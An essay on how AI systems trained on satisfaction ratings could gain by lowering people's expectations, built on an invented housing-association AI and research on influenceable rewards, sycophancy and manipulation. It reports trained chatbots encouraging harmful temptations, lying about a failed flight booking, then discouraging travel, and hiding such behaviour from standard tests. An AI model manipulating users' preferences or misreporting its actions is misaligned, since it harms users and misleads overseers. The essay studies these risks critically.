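Suppose a housing association trains an AI system to maximize its tenants' satisfaction, and lets it handle both repairs and conversations with tenants. (The numbers in this example are invented.) One tenant, Mina, has a damp flat. Her satisfaction is her conditions minus her aspiration level, and the system has 12 units of effort to use on her. Improving her conditions by one point takes 4 units, because someone has to find the leak and pay a builder. Lowering her aspiration level by one point takes 1 unit, because it only requires conversation.

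| How the system spends 12 units | Conditions | Aspirations | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On repairs | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| On repairs, if her aspirations rise by 0.6 for each point of improvement | +3 | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| On lowering her expectations | 0 | −12 | +12 |

If repairs don't raise her aspirations, the system will choose repairs only if lowering her aspirations by a point takes more than 4 units, or if improving her conditions by a point takes less than 1. If repairs do raise her aspirations, each point of improvement adds only 0.4 to her satisfaction, so raising her satisfaction by a full point through repairs takes 10 units. The system would then choose repairs only if lowering her aspirations by a point took more than 10 units, or if improving her conditions by a point took less than 0.4.

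Lowering someone's expectations probably gets harder as she resists. Suppose the first point takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. If repairs don't raise Mina's expectations, the system can use 6 units to lower them by three points and the other 6 for repairs, which together raise her satisfaction by 4.5 points. But if her expectations rise by 0.6 for each point of improvement, gaining a point of satisfaction through repairs takes 10 units, while lowering her expectations by even a fifth point takes only 5. The system will then put all its units into lowering her expectations, and the flat will stay damp.

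Some people's expectations will be harder to lower than others'. The Germans who fell into poverty stayed dissatisfied for years, which suggests it is hard to lower the expectations of someone who remembers better times. But the slum families who lost the TECHO lottery gave up their new hopes within months without anyone persuading them to. If better conditions raised someone's aspirations by more than one point for each point of improvement, as may have happened in Andhra Pradesh, the system would have to leave her conditions alone to maximize her satisfaction, even if repairs were free.

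### A reward function that the AI can change

Most methods for training AI systems assume that people's preferences stay the same. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a model without this assumption. An AI acts in a series of steps, and each action can change both the world and the person's "cognitive state", written θ. Her cognitive state includes anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person in state θ gives a score R[θ, t] to what happens at step t. Her reward function changes whenever θ does, so she can score the same events differently next year than she does now.

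Carroll and colleagues define θ so broadly because current methods for learning what people value can't separate preferences from moods and mistaken beliefs. The model therefore covers a change in what Mina wants, what she feels, or how she answers.

If a person's evaluations can change, the designer has to decide which of them count. One option is to score each step by how the person evaluates it at the time. Over H steps, the AI then maximizes

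real-time reward = Σ R[θ(t), t]

where Σ means the sum over all the steps. This is close to asking Mina every day how satisfied she is and adding up the answers. Another option is to let the person as she is at the end judge everything that has happened:

final reward = Σ R[θ(H), t]

This is more like asking her to look back at the end of her tenancy. It seems sensible if people grow wiser with time, but it ignores any objections she had along the way but no longer has.

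Carroll and colleagues illustrate the danger with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. Its designers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. So it reassures her and supports her old eating habits, and she ends up truly satisfied. Her health is no better, but she no longer expects much of herself. When she first asked for help, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

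### Why influence pays from the third step

In the model's main numerical example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He dislikes them at first, so he gives −100 to a step in which the AI shows him some and 10 to a step in which it does nothing. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to a step with conspiracy theories and −100 to a step without them. The table shows the resulting totals.

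| Steps | Real-time or final reward if the AI does nothing | Real-time reward if it always shows them | Final reward if it always shows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

With real-time reward, influencing Bob raises the AI's total reward from the third step on, when his later high scores outweigh his first score of −100. With final reward, influencing him raises the total immediately, because the converted Bob also scores the step that converted him.

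Satisfaction scores can rise this way without anyone planning it. Mina might give a very low score to the first conversation in which the system tells her to stop hoping for a dry flat, then high scores to similar conversations once she has stopped hoping.

Carroll and colleagues say an AI influences a person if her evaluations develop differently from how they would have if it had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences her. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) They then prove a theorem about real-time reward, for cases with two possible cognitive states and no element of chance. The AI can move the person from her original state to the other one, and she can never go back. Let r be the average reward per step in the long run. If

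r(after influence) − r(best policy without influence) > ε

for some positive margin ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the number of steps is large enough.

The reason is that influence has a one-off cost, while its benefit comes back at every step. Suppose Mina would rate her days 6 out of 10 if the system just did its job. If it spends two weeks arguing her out of her hopes, she will rate those days 3, and every later day 7. Over H days, the totals are

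without influence: 6H

with influence: 3 × 14 + 7 × (H − 14) = 7H − 56

Influencing her earns the system higher total ratings when H is more than 56. The system would therefore lower her hopes if it counted a whole year's ratings, but not if it counted only the next month's.

Bob doesn't quite satisfy the theorem's conditions, because he returns to his old views whenever the AI does nothing, but his case works in much the same way. At the first step, influencing him scores 110 points less than doing nothing. It scores 90 more at each later step, so its total is higher from the third step on.

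The theorem is about the best possible policies, and training may not find them. A system that learned by trial and error might stop arguing with Mina after three days of bad ratings. The theorem also doesn't imply that influence will lower anyone's expectations. Bob, for example, acquires a new desire, which the AI then satisfies. To predict that a system would lower expectations, we also need to assume that this is the easiest way to raise the score, as it is in the damp flat example.

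### An earlier warning and a defence of the sum

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, had already warned of this in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Carroll and colleagues summarize it, an AI that simply optimizes for people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Russell's own proposal faces this problem too. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the book's three principles for safe AI, one of which is that a machine's only objective should be to "maximize the realization of human preferences". A machine can pursue that objective by changing either the world or the preferences. According to *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a review of the book, Russell asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who now prefers A to B to choose to prefer B to A.

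Someone who thinks welfare is satisfaction might answer yes, if you would be more satisfied afterwards. On this view, if Bob's scores are right, the AI should convert him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes both that we can add up a person's scores over time and that a point from the earlier Bob is worth the same as a point from the later one. Philosophers and economists dispute both.

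The scores could also change once Bob understood how the AI uses them. If the earlier Bob learned that his −100 isn't enough to protect him over ten steps, he could score conversion at −10,000 instead. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. To settle the matter, we would need to know how much each Bob really cares, which the scores were supposed to measure.

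### From the model to real training

Carroll and colleagues argue that some common training methods resemble these objectives. Designers of recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, often use clicks or other engagement as the reward. People click according to what they want at that moment, so a system that maximizes clicks over a long period maximizes something like real-time reward. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, mentions Russell's example of YouTube's recommender, which reportedly nudged people towards extreme political views because that made it easier to keep them watching.

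Developers often train chatbots on human feedback, by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. People judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. This resembles final reward if each word counts as a step. But if each whole answer counts as a step, the horizon is only one step, so the theorem on long horizons doesn't apply.

The comparisons also rely on idealized assumptions, such as that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes. The people who rate a chatbot's answers are often not the people who will use it. A system that learns from paid raters has an incentive to influence them, and that incentive may or may not carry over to its users. The housing association's system gets its ratings from the tenants, so its incentive applies directly to Mina.

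### Four ways to lower Mina's expectations

The housing association has a scheme for moving tenants to dry flats, but the system can keep Mina from taking an interest in it by mentioning it last, calling it unrealistic for someone in her position, or attaching a long form to it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that people tend to prefer activities that are easy for them. If moving looks difficult enough, Mina may stop wanting to, perhaps without noticing that anything is missing. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that by ranking and describing people's options, AI systems can make some futures seem reachable and others harder to see. He thinks this can happen even when people have plenty of options.

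The system can also choose whom Mina compares herself with. She will probably expect less if it tells her that most flats in her building have more mould than hers, and more if it sends her pictures of the renovated flats across the road. Both messages may be true. Franklin and colleagues point out that people respond to what others do and to what others approve of, and the system can choose which examples of either to show her.

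An AI can also praise acceptance. It might thank Mina, a tenant, warmly whenever she says she is managing, and answer her complaints with just a reference number. Franklin and colleagues emphasize that people's preferences often change to match their behaviour, so a tenant who says every week that she is managing may come to believe it.

Finally, the system can change how she answers. If it asks for her rating in July, when the walls are dry, she will give a higher one. It could also cause a scale shift by describing a 10 as "as good as anyone can expect in an old building".

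Some of these methods also affect what Mina does. If she loses interest in moving, she won't apply for a dry flat even if the form becomes shorter. An economist who inferred her wants from her choices would conclude that she likes where she lives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that shape people's choices while responding to them. Such a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it has created or narrowed.

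A chatbot can also raise satisfaction by encouraging false hopes. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, in southern China, who wrote poems. Over several months a chatbot praised them, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and sent him to a meeting place to sign it. When he realized that the chatbot had made everything up, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. The case doesn't show that training on satisfaction scores caused this. But such promises might raise a system's score if it counted only this month's ratings, whereas a score covering several years would also include the disappointment. Lowering expectations carries less risk of disappointment, so it works better over a long period.

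### Inside a virtual world

In an ordinary block of flats, other people can undo the system's work. Mina's sister might tell her about the transfer scheme, or a neighbour might move and invite her to see his new flat. In a virtual world, a computer-generated environment where people might work, meet and spend most of their time, the designer could prevent all of this.

The designer of a virtual world decides what exists there and what each inhabitant can find, so it can hide a better neighbourhood from anyone who doesn't live in it. The designer also chooses the neighbours, and could include artificial characters who are always slightly worse off than the person beside them and who admire people for being content with what they have. If the designer runs the satisfaction surveys too, it can decide when to ask people about their lives and what the top of the scale means. An AI system that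 designed the world and was rewarded for its inhabitants' satisfaction would control all of these routes to higher satisfaction at once.

However, conditions could also be much easier to improve in a virtual world, where a mansion may take little more computation to draw than a hut. Suppose that improving someone's housing by one point takes 0.5 units of effort instead of 4. With 12 units, the system can improve her conditions by 24 points, while lowering her aspirations would gain 12. If her aspirations stay the same, it should build the mansion. But if they rise by 0.6 points for each point of improvement, the mansion adds only 9.6 points to her satisfaction, and lowering her aspirations is again the better choice.

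Ruan also expects human attention, care and positional goods to remain scarce even if AI systems can do most mental work. Positional goods are valuable only because most people don't have them, like the best view in a city. A designer could give everyone a mansion but not a devoted human friend, so it might be easier to make people content with artificial friends.

A virtual world also makes it hard to say what counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's evaluations develop with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. We can roughly imagine Mina's life without the housing system. But if someone grew up in a world that an AI built, it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean, since that world wouldn't exist without the AI. The researchers admit that this baseline can be hard to define, and recommend more caution where it is.

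Even with a clear baseline, their definition can miss neglect. Suppose the women of Andhra Pradesh had an AI assistant before the government programme arrived, and it never told them their water was dirty. If nobody else would have told them either, their evaluations would have been the same without the assistant, so by this definition it didn't influence them. The assistant might still earn more real-time reward by staying silent, since the women became more discontented once they knew. If people's expectations are already low, the system can score well by not raising them.

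### No intent to deceive

A system could learn to lower expectations without anyone planning it. Suppose the housing system varies its replies at random, and some of them mention the transfer scheme. Tenants who hear about the scheme start to think about moving, and rate their flats lower that month. Training then makes such replies less common. After many rounds the system hardly ever mentions the scheme, although nobody told it to leave it out and it may contain nothing like a plan to lower tenants' hopes. Someone who checked its messages for lies might not find any.

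Carroll and colleagues define influence broadly enough to include such side effects. Their example is an AI that earns reward only for acting as randomly as possible. It gains nothing by changing what people want, but its random actions may do so anyway. Some earlier definitions count only changes that would help the AI score better. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they doubt that accidental influence is always harmless.

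The people affected may also sincerely approve. Alice is pleased with her assistant, and a resigned Mina might recommend the housing system to her friends. Ji uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting to explain what may still be wrong. People opt for a new life when they see that they face a big decision and make it, and they drift into one through inertia or circumstance. Ji accepts that someone may be happy with a life she drifted into and miserable in one she opted for, but he objects that an AI can give people the impression that they opted when they drifted.

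Their approval is therefore poor evidence that the influence was good for them. If a system is rewarded for approval, training will favour whatever produces it, including changes in the standards by which people judge. Colburn's test may reveal more, because it depends on whether a preference would survive if the person learned where it came from. Franklin and colleagues apply his view to technology and conclude that manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and character planning are acceptable. If Mina learned that the system had praised her patience because this cost less than hiring a builder, she would probably want the builder. But she might say she has got used to the flat and doesn't care how it happened.

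### Helping people accept what they can't change

A nurse who helps a dying man give up hope of a cure lowers his aspirations, and he may feel much better as a result. Ruth might have been glad of similar help in the months after her accident. An AI that never lowered anyone's expectations would be cruel to someone with an incurable disease.

The formal model can't distinguish these cases from Alice's or Bob's. Carroll and colleagues show this with Diana, who is tired and lies on the couch looking at her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but after exercising she is full of energy, glad she was nudged, and wants to be nudged in future even when she is tired. Her scores in the model are the same as Bob's, with −100 for the first unwanted nudge and 100 for each nudge once she has changed. Yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to what the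 other AI does to Bob, so the difference must lie in something the model leaves out.

It matters whether a better life is really out of reach. The nurse can't cure her patient, but the housing association can repair a leak. It also matters whether whoever decides what is possible benefits from the answer. The nurse gains nothing by calling a disease incurable, but the housing system gains whenever it treats a repair as impossible and lowers Mina's expectations instead, so its judgement of what can be repaired deserves less trust.

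It also matters whether a method still works when it is explained. The nurse can tell her patient that she is trying to help him live with his illness, and her help will work just as well, but the housing system's methods would work much less well if it explained them.

We could also ask people whether they agree. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it made them better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that the nudge may have changed the preferences they judge by. He suggests that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. The dying man may well approve both times, but the original Alice and the original Bob would refuse.

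But Diana would also refuse while she is on the couch, so Pettigrew's test rules out some help that people later welcome. She could avoid this by giving the trainer permission in advance, on a day when she has plenty of energy. Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests, but the assistant failed her by not following that instruction. Advance permission doesn't fully solve the problem, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would happily authorize a lifetime of conspiracy theories, and we would still have to decide which version of Bob may give permission.

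Asking people whether they agree is least useful when they have already adapted. If an AI told Sunita that a good wife is right to eat last, she would have agreed before the conversation and would still agree after it. The conversation would pass Pettigrew's test, even though she would still be anaemic.

Mina's case is also less clear if the housing association can afford to repair only half of its flats this year. The system could then reasonably help her live with the damp for a while, but it would have to tell her about the transfer scheme and how long she is likely to wait for the repair. The association would also need to keep counting her flat as damp when it plans next year's repairs, even if she has learned to put up with it.

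## Have AI systems been observed doing this?

Mina and her housing system are imaginary. Some researchers have found that a real system changed what people want, and others that people approved of a system that did them no good. None of these studies measured people's conditions, aspirations and satisfaction separately, so none directly shows a system making people more satisfied by lowering their aspirations.

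### Changing what people want

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated recommenders to test whether they would shift their users' tastes. Each simulated user had preferences that gave a value to every item. The recommender showed her a list, she picked an item, and her preferences could change before she saw the next list. The rule for these changes came from an earlier model of how preferences shift.

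When the recommender chose items at random, users' tastes stayed fairly varied. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement made their tastes converge. One that optimized only for users' current tastes did the same to a lesser degree.

To measure unwanted influence, the researchers compared how much a user valued what she picked with how much she would have valued it if her tastes had developed without the recommender. For example, a woman whom a recommender has turned into a football fan might value a clip at 9 when she would otherwise have valued it at 3, a difference of 6. The long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one on a measure built from such differences.

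This shows that a system can learn through training to shift people's tastes, if tastes change the way the simulation assumes. It can't show how easily real people's tastes change, and Carroll and colleagues wrote at the time that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. As with Bob, the shifts also don't have to lower anyone's expectations, since a recommender may gain clicks by turning a lukewarm football fan into a keen one.

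Some evidence about real recommenders also doesn't show that people's preferences changed. Franklin and colleagues cite research that found a recommender will suggest extremist content to keep people engaged. This is evidence of what the system offered people, but not of what they wanted after seeing it.

An experiment with chatbots comes closer. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. People with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. All three ran on the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers instructed the flattering one to support whatever the user thought.

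Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They generally preferred friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted throughout the study.

However, this isn't an adaptive preference, since nobody's friends had become less available. Some people may have learned that they liked talking to the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that feeling understood by it accounts for 59% of the effect. This estimate is less certain than the effect itself because they couldn't randomly assign people to feel understood.

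### Approval from people who are no better off

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users, with other language models supplying the ratings. They started with a small model that had already had safety training. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged these users to give in to the temptation.

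In another version, only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from information it had about them, such as that they were gullible or relied heavily on their therapist. It kept giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The researchers made some of the simulated users easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such advice. It does show that a few could be enough for a model to learn to give it. A developer could also overlook the problem, because the trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores didn't differ at all. A lack of reports of such advice from a deployed chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it treats everyone well.

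Real users' ratings seem to have contributed to a failure at OpenAI in April 2025. The company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

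The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI then released it.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. OpenAI made several changes at once, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, the company also said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Feedback over a longer period might have revealed regret about impulsive decisions. But it would also increase the incentive to change people's standards, as it did when Mina's system counted a whole year of ratings.

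Experiments can measure how much people approve of a chatbot and how it affects the same people's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), some participants read an imagined conversation and others talked to a chatbot about a conflict of their own. Both groups rated a flattering chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality than another chatbot's, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary of the research, flattery also made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. Whether this leaves someone worse off depends on whether she was in the wrong, and a chatbot that always agrees with her can't help her find that out.

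Similarly, in the three-week experiment, people with the flattering chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than people with the neutral one. But they were no more intellectually humble, felt no better understood by other people, and were less satisfied with their social lives. In a separate study, 500 people briefly tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

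These experiments show how flattery affects people, but not how often they encounter it, because the researchers made the chatbots flatter users. For the three-week study, they also chose topics where agreeing with the user could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

### Ratings in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Claude is a chatbot made by Anthropic, where both lead researchers worked. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read and classify the conversations, looking for cases in which the chatbot might give users false beliefs, take over their moral judgements, or make personal decisions for them. For example, some users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic interest and seemed to send its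 messages word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user actually seemed to have adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice, often with signs of regret.

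Ratings therefore seem to reveal some harms that people notice but not others that they overlook. A person may give a chatbot a thumbs up after it convinces him of a conspiracy theory because he believes he has learned the truth, much as Sunita is satisfied because she sees nothing wrong with eating last.

The comparison is limited because only some users rate their conversations, and we don't know how the same people would have rated different answers. The pattern was the same across topics, though, so it isn't just that people rate personal conversations more generously. The classifications are also rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's judgement, but there were only four levels, from none to severe.

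Training on people's preferences also doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and whose scores developers use as a reward in training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that this model scored highest didn't make harmful answers much more or less common.

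### Talking someone out of a flight

The closest match to Mina's housing system is another of Williams and colleagues' simulations. A user asks a chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying and learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by asking if they were sure they wanted to go to New York in such weather.

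This is like Aesop's fable, except that an adviser tells the fox the grapes are sour. The chatbot can't supply what the user wants, so it gives her reasons not to want it. She could have booked on another website, just as Mina could have used the transfer scheme.

But the user was a language model, and the researchers didn't measure whether its preference for travel weakened afterwards. Its rating of a conversation also doesn't measure satisfaction with a life or a home. The experiment shows that training can produce the kind of message that might lower someone's expectations, but not that such messages work on people.

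### Raising the bar for friends

The evidence from real people points the other way. In the three-week experiment, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. This difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, the flattering chatbot's user would be less satisfied about 56% of the time.

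The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In the simple equation, conditions stayed the same and aspirations rose, so satisfaction fell. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. For those who used the flattering chatbot, the difference was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the loss of satisfaction.

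This is a reasonable interpretation, but the researchers didn't ask people what they would consider a good conversation with a friend. The amount of time friends spend together also doesn't show how well that time went. The flattering chatbot gave more self-centred advice, and its users were more inclined to follow it, so some of them may have got on worse with their friends. However, its users didn't report feeling significantly less understood by other people, which is some evidence against this. In a further study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot also didn't make participants more likely to blame the other person in a conflict.

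"Expectations" can mean what people predict or the standard they apply, and one may rise while the other falls. In another of the group's experiments, 592 people discussed a problem with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the flattering chatbot predicted that making that person understand would take more effort, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough.

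These people expected less of their friends in one sense, and some may have wanted to talk to them less. Someone who stopped wanting her friends' understanding because it seemed too hard to get would resemble the fox. But someone else might want to talk less because she had nothing left to say after a long conversation. People who had adapted to getting less from their friends should also be more content with them, but the three-week study found less satisfaction.

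People who treat chatbots as partners are harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who gave the chatbot a name and an anniversary, told it they loved it, and compared it favourably with human partners. Some said they couldn't find anyone in real life. A man who says this may have given up hope of a human partner and settled for a chatbot, or he may find people disappointing because the chatbot is always patient. We can't tell which from his conversations, because we don't know what he wanted before he started using it.

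If a developer rewards a system for people's satisfaction with the chatbot, making their friends seem less understanding doesn't lower the system's score and may raise it. If the developer instead rewards people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole, this would lower the score, and the system would score higher by persuading people to expect less of everyone.

### A test with virtual flats

An online game could test whether a system lowers people's expectations, without requiring anyone to live in a damp flat. Each participant would have a virtual flat for a month and do small paid tasks there. Faults such as broken heating would slow the tasks, giving her a real reason to want repairs. An AI manager would talk to her and divide a limited budget between repairs and conversation.

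The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three kinds of manager. They would train the first on tenants' satisfaction ratings and the second on the actual state of the flats. The third would also be trained on satisfaction ratings, but could send only standard repair notices. If satisfaction rose most where the manager could talk freely, even though the flats were no better, conversation would be the likely reason.

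Before and after the month, an interviewer independent of the manager would show each participant pictures of ten flats, ordered from worst to best. To measure her aspirations, the interviewer would ask which was the worst flat she would find acceptable. The game's records would place her current flat on the same scale. She would also rate her satisfaction and say how much of her earnings she would pay to move into the best flat, with a real chance of having to pay. The table gives invented results for each of three things the manager might have done.

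| | State of her flat | Worst acceptable flat | Satisfaction | Would pay to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 6 | 4 | £5 |
| After repairs | 7 | 6 | 7 | £2 |
| After lowered expectations | 4 | 3 | 7 | £2 |
| After a scale shift | 4 | 6 | 7 | £5 |

Satisfaction rises to 7 in all three cases, but the other columns differ. You can tell the repairs from the other two cases by the state of the flat. If her expectations have fallen, she will accept a worse flat and pay less to leave hers. A change in how she uses the scale affects neither answer.

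For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

If the effect were as small as the one on social satisfaction (d = 0.2), each group would need about 400 people. The researchers should also train several managers of each kind, because with only one they couldn't tell whether the result came from the reward or from chance variation in a single training run.

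A negative result would mean little if training had failed to raise satisfaction at all. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, but this was so unstable that it didn't increase harmful behaviour much more than training over one or two steps. A manager might therefore leave expectations alone only because it hadn't learned how to lower them.

At the end, the interviewer could explain how the manager had earned its reward and ask participants again which flat they would accept. If a participant then returned to her old standard, the lower one would have failed Colburn's test. However, she would still remember what she used to want after a month in a virtual flat, while someone who has lived with damp for twenty years may not. A housing association could then run a trial with real tenants, in which surveyors measured the damp and builders repaired whatever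 the surveyors found, however satisfied the tenants said they were.

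## What could keep an AI from gaining by lowered expectations?

The housing association's system gains from Mina's resignation because its reward is her satisfaction, however she came to be satisfied. One remedy is to base the reward on her judgement at another time, or on someone else's judgement. Carroll and colleagues compare six such objectives, along with one that scores each step as the person sees it at the time and one that scores each step as the person sees it at the end.

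We should also test these objectives on someone whose expectations are already low. Suppose an AI assistant plans the meals for the household of Sunita, the anaemic woman who thinks a wife should eat last. The invented scores below show how she and Mina would rate a day, now and if their preferences changed. An improvement means a dry flat for Mina and, for Sunita, eating with her husband and sons and getting as much food as they do.

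| Who is judging | If nothing improves | If conditions improve |
|---|---|---|
| Mina now | 2 | 8 |
| Mina, once she has given up hope | 7 | 8 |
| Sunita now | 8 | 4 |
| Sunita, if she came to want an equal share | 3 | 9 |

A system rewarded for daily ratings gains 5 points a day by talking Mina out of her hopes, and only 1 more point a day if it then repairs the flat. Sunita's assistant could gain only 1 point a day by changing both what she thinks and what she eats, so it has little incentive to try.

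### Keeping to the first preferences

One of the six objectives scores everything by the preferences the person had at the start:

initial reward = Σ R[θ(0), t]

If Mina gives up hope and rates her damp flat a 7, the new rating doesn't count, because the flat is still a 2 by her original standards. The system can raise its score only by repairing the flat.

The same rule works against Sunita. She now rates a day on which she eats last 8 and a day on which she eats with the men 4, so the assistant does best if nothing changes. Suppose she stayed with a cousin whose family eats together, and came home wanting an equal share. The assistant would still use her old ratings, and could gain 4 points a day by talking her out of asking for change.

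Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he loses interest. Asking people their preferences again every year wouldn't necessarily help, since Bob and Sunita would give the same answers as before. And if Mina had lost some hopes since she was last asked, the AI would accept her lowered expectations as her new preferences.

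So the rule that protects Mina also keeps Sunita deprived. A designer can't tell the two cases apart from the structure of the scores, because each woman has one set of preferences now and could develop another. We know how damp and anaemia harm people, and that is why we think Mina's first preferences deserve protection and Sunita's don't.

First preferences can also be a poor guide to a person's own future. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate it and rate every step −10. An assistant that follows his first preferences will make him a poet and keep him at it. This changes what he wants, even though the assistant's designers may have chosen this objective because it seemed to give the AI no reason to change anyone.

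### What she would have wanted anyway

To avoid lock-in, the designer could score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the AI. If those preferences are uncertain, the designer would weight each possible set by its probability.

This stops the system from profiting by any resignation it causes, but not by resignation that would have come anyway, as it did for the families who lost the TECHO lottery. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Mina would have given up by next year without the system. A repair is worth 6 points to her if she is still hopeful and 1 point if she has given up, so the system's gain from the repair is

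0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5

That is less than half of what it would be if the system went by her preferences today. If repairs are expensive, the flat may stay damp.

Sunita does a little better than before. If a government programme would have changed her mind anyway, the assistant has no reason to resist the change and may even help her get an equal share. But it can't gain by being the one to change her mind, so she goes on eating last if nobody else would have changed it.

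A stricter objective lets the AI maximize the person's ratings at each moment, but only if her preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. This rules out talking Mina out of her hopes. Read literally, the rule may also forbid the repair, because people who get a better home often start to expect more, which changes how they evaluate things. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing.

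### One step ahead

A system that looks only one step ahead can't accept a lower rating today to get better ratings later, so it won't tell Mina to stop hoping if she dislikes hearing that.

But some influence is rewarded immediately. If Mina enjoys being praised for her patience, the system will praise her, regardless of how that affects her hopes in the long run. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts people immediately but makes them trust the recommendations less afterwards. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

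The rule also prevents a lot of useful help. A system that looks one day ahead would never send for a builder, because the noise and dust come today and the flat is dry only next week. Sunita's assistant would have no reason to mention anaemia if the subject spoiled her afternoon.

### A chosen set of preferences

The designer could instead treat one set of preferences as correct and score everything by it. One such proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want on reflection. Other proposals correct people's choices for known biases.

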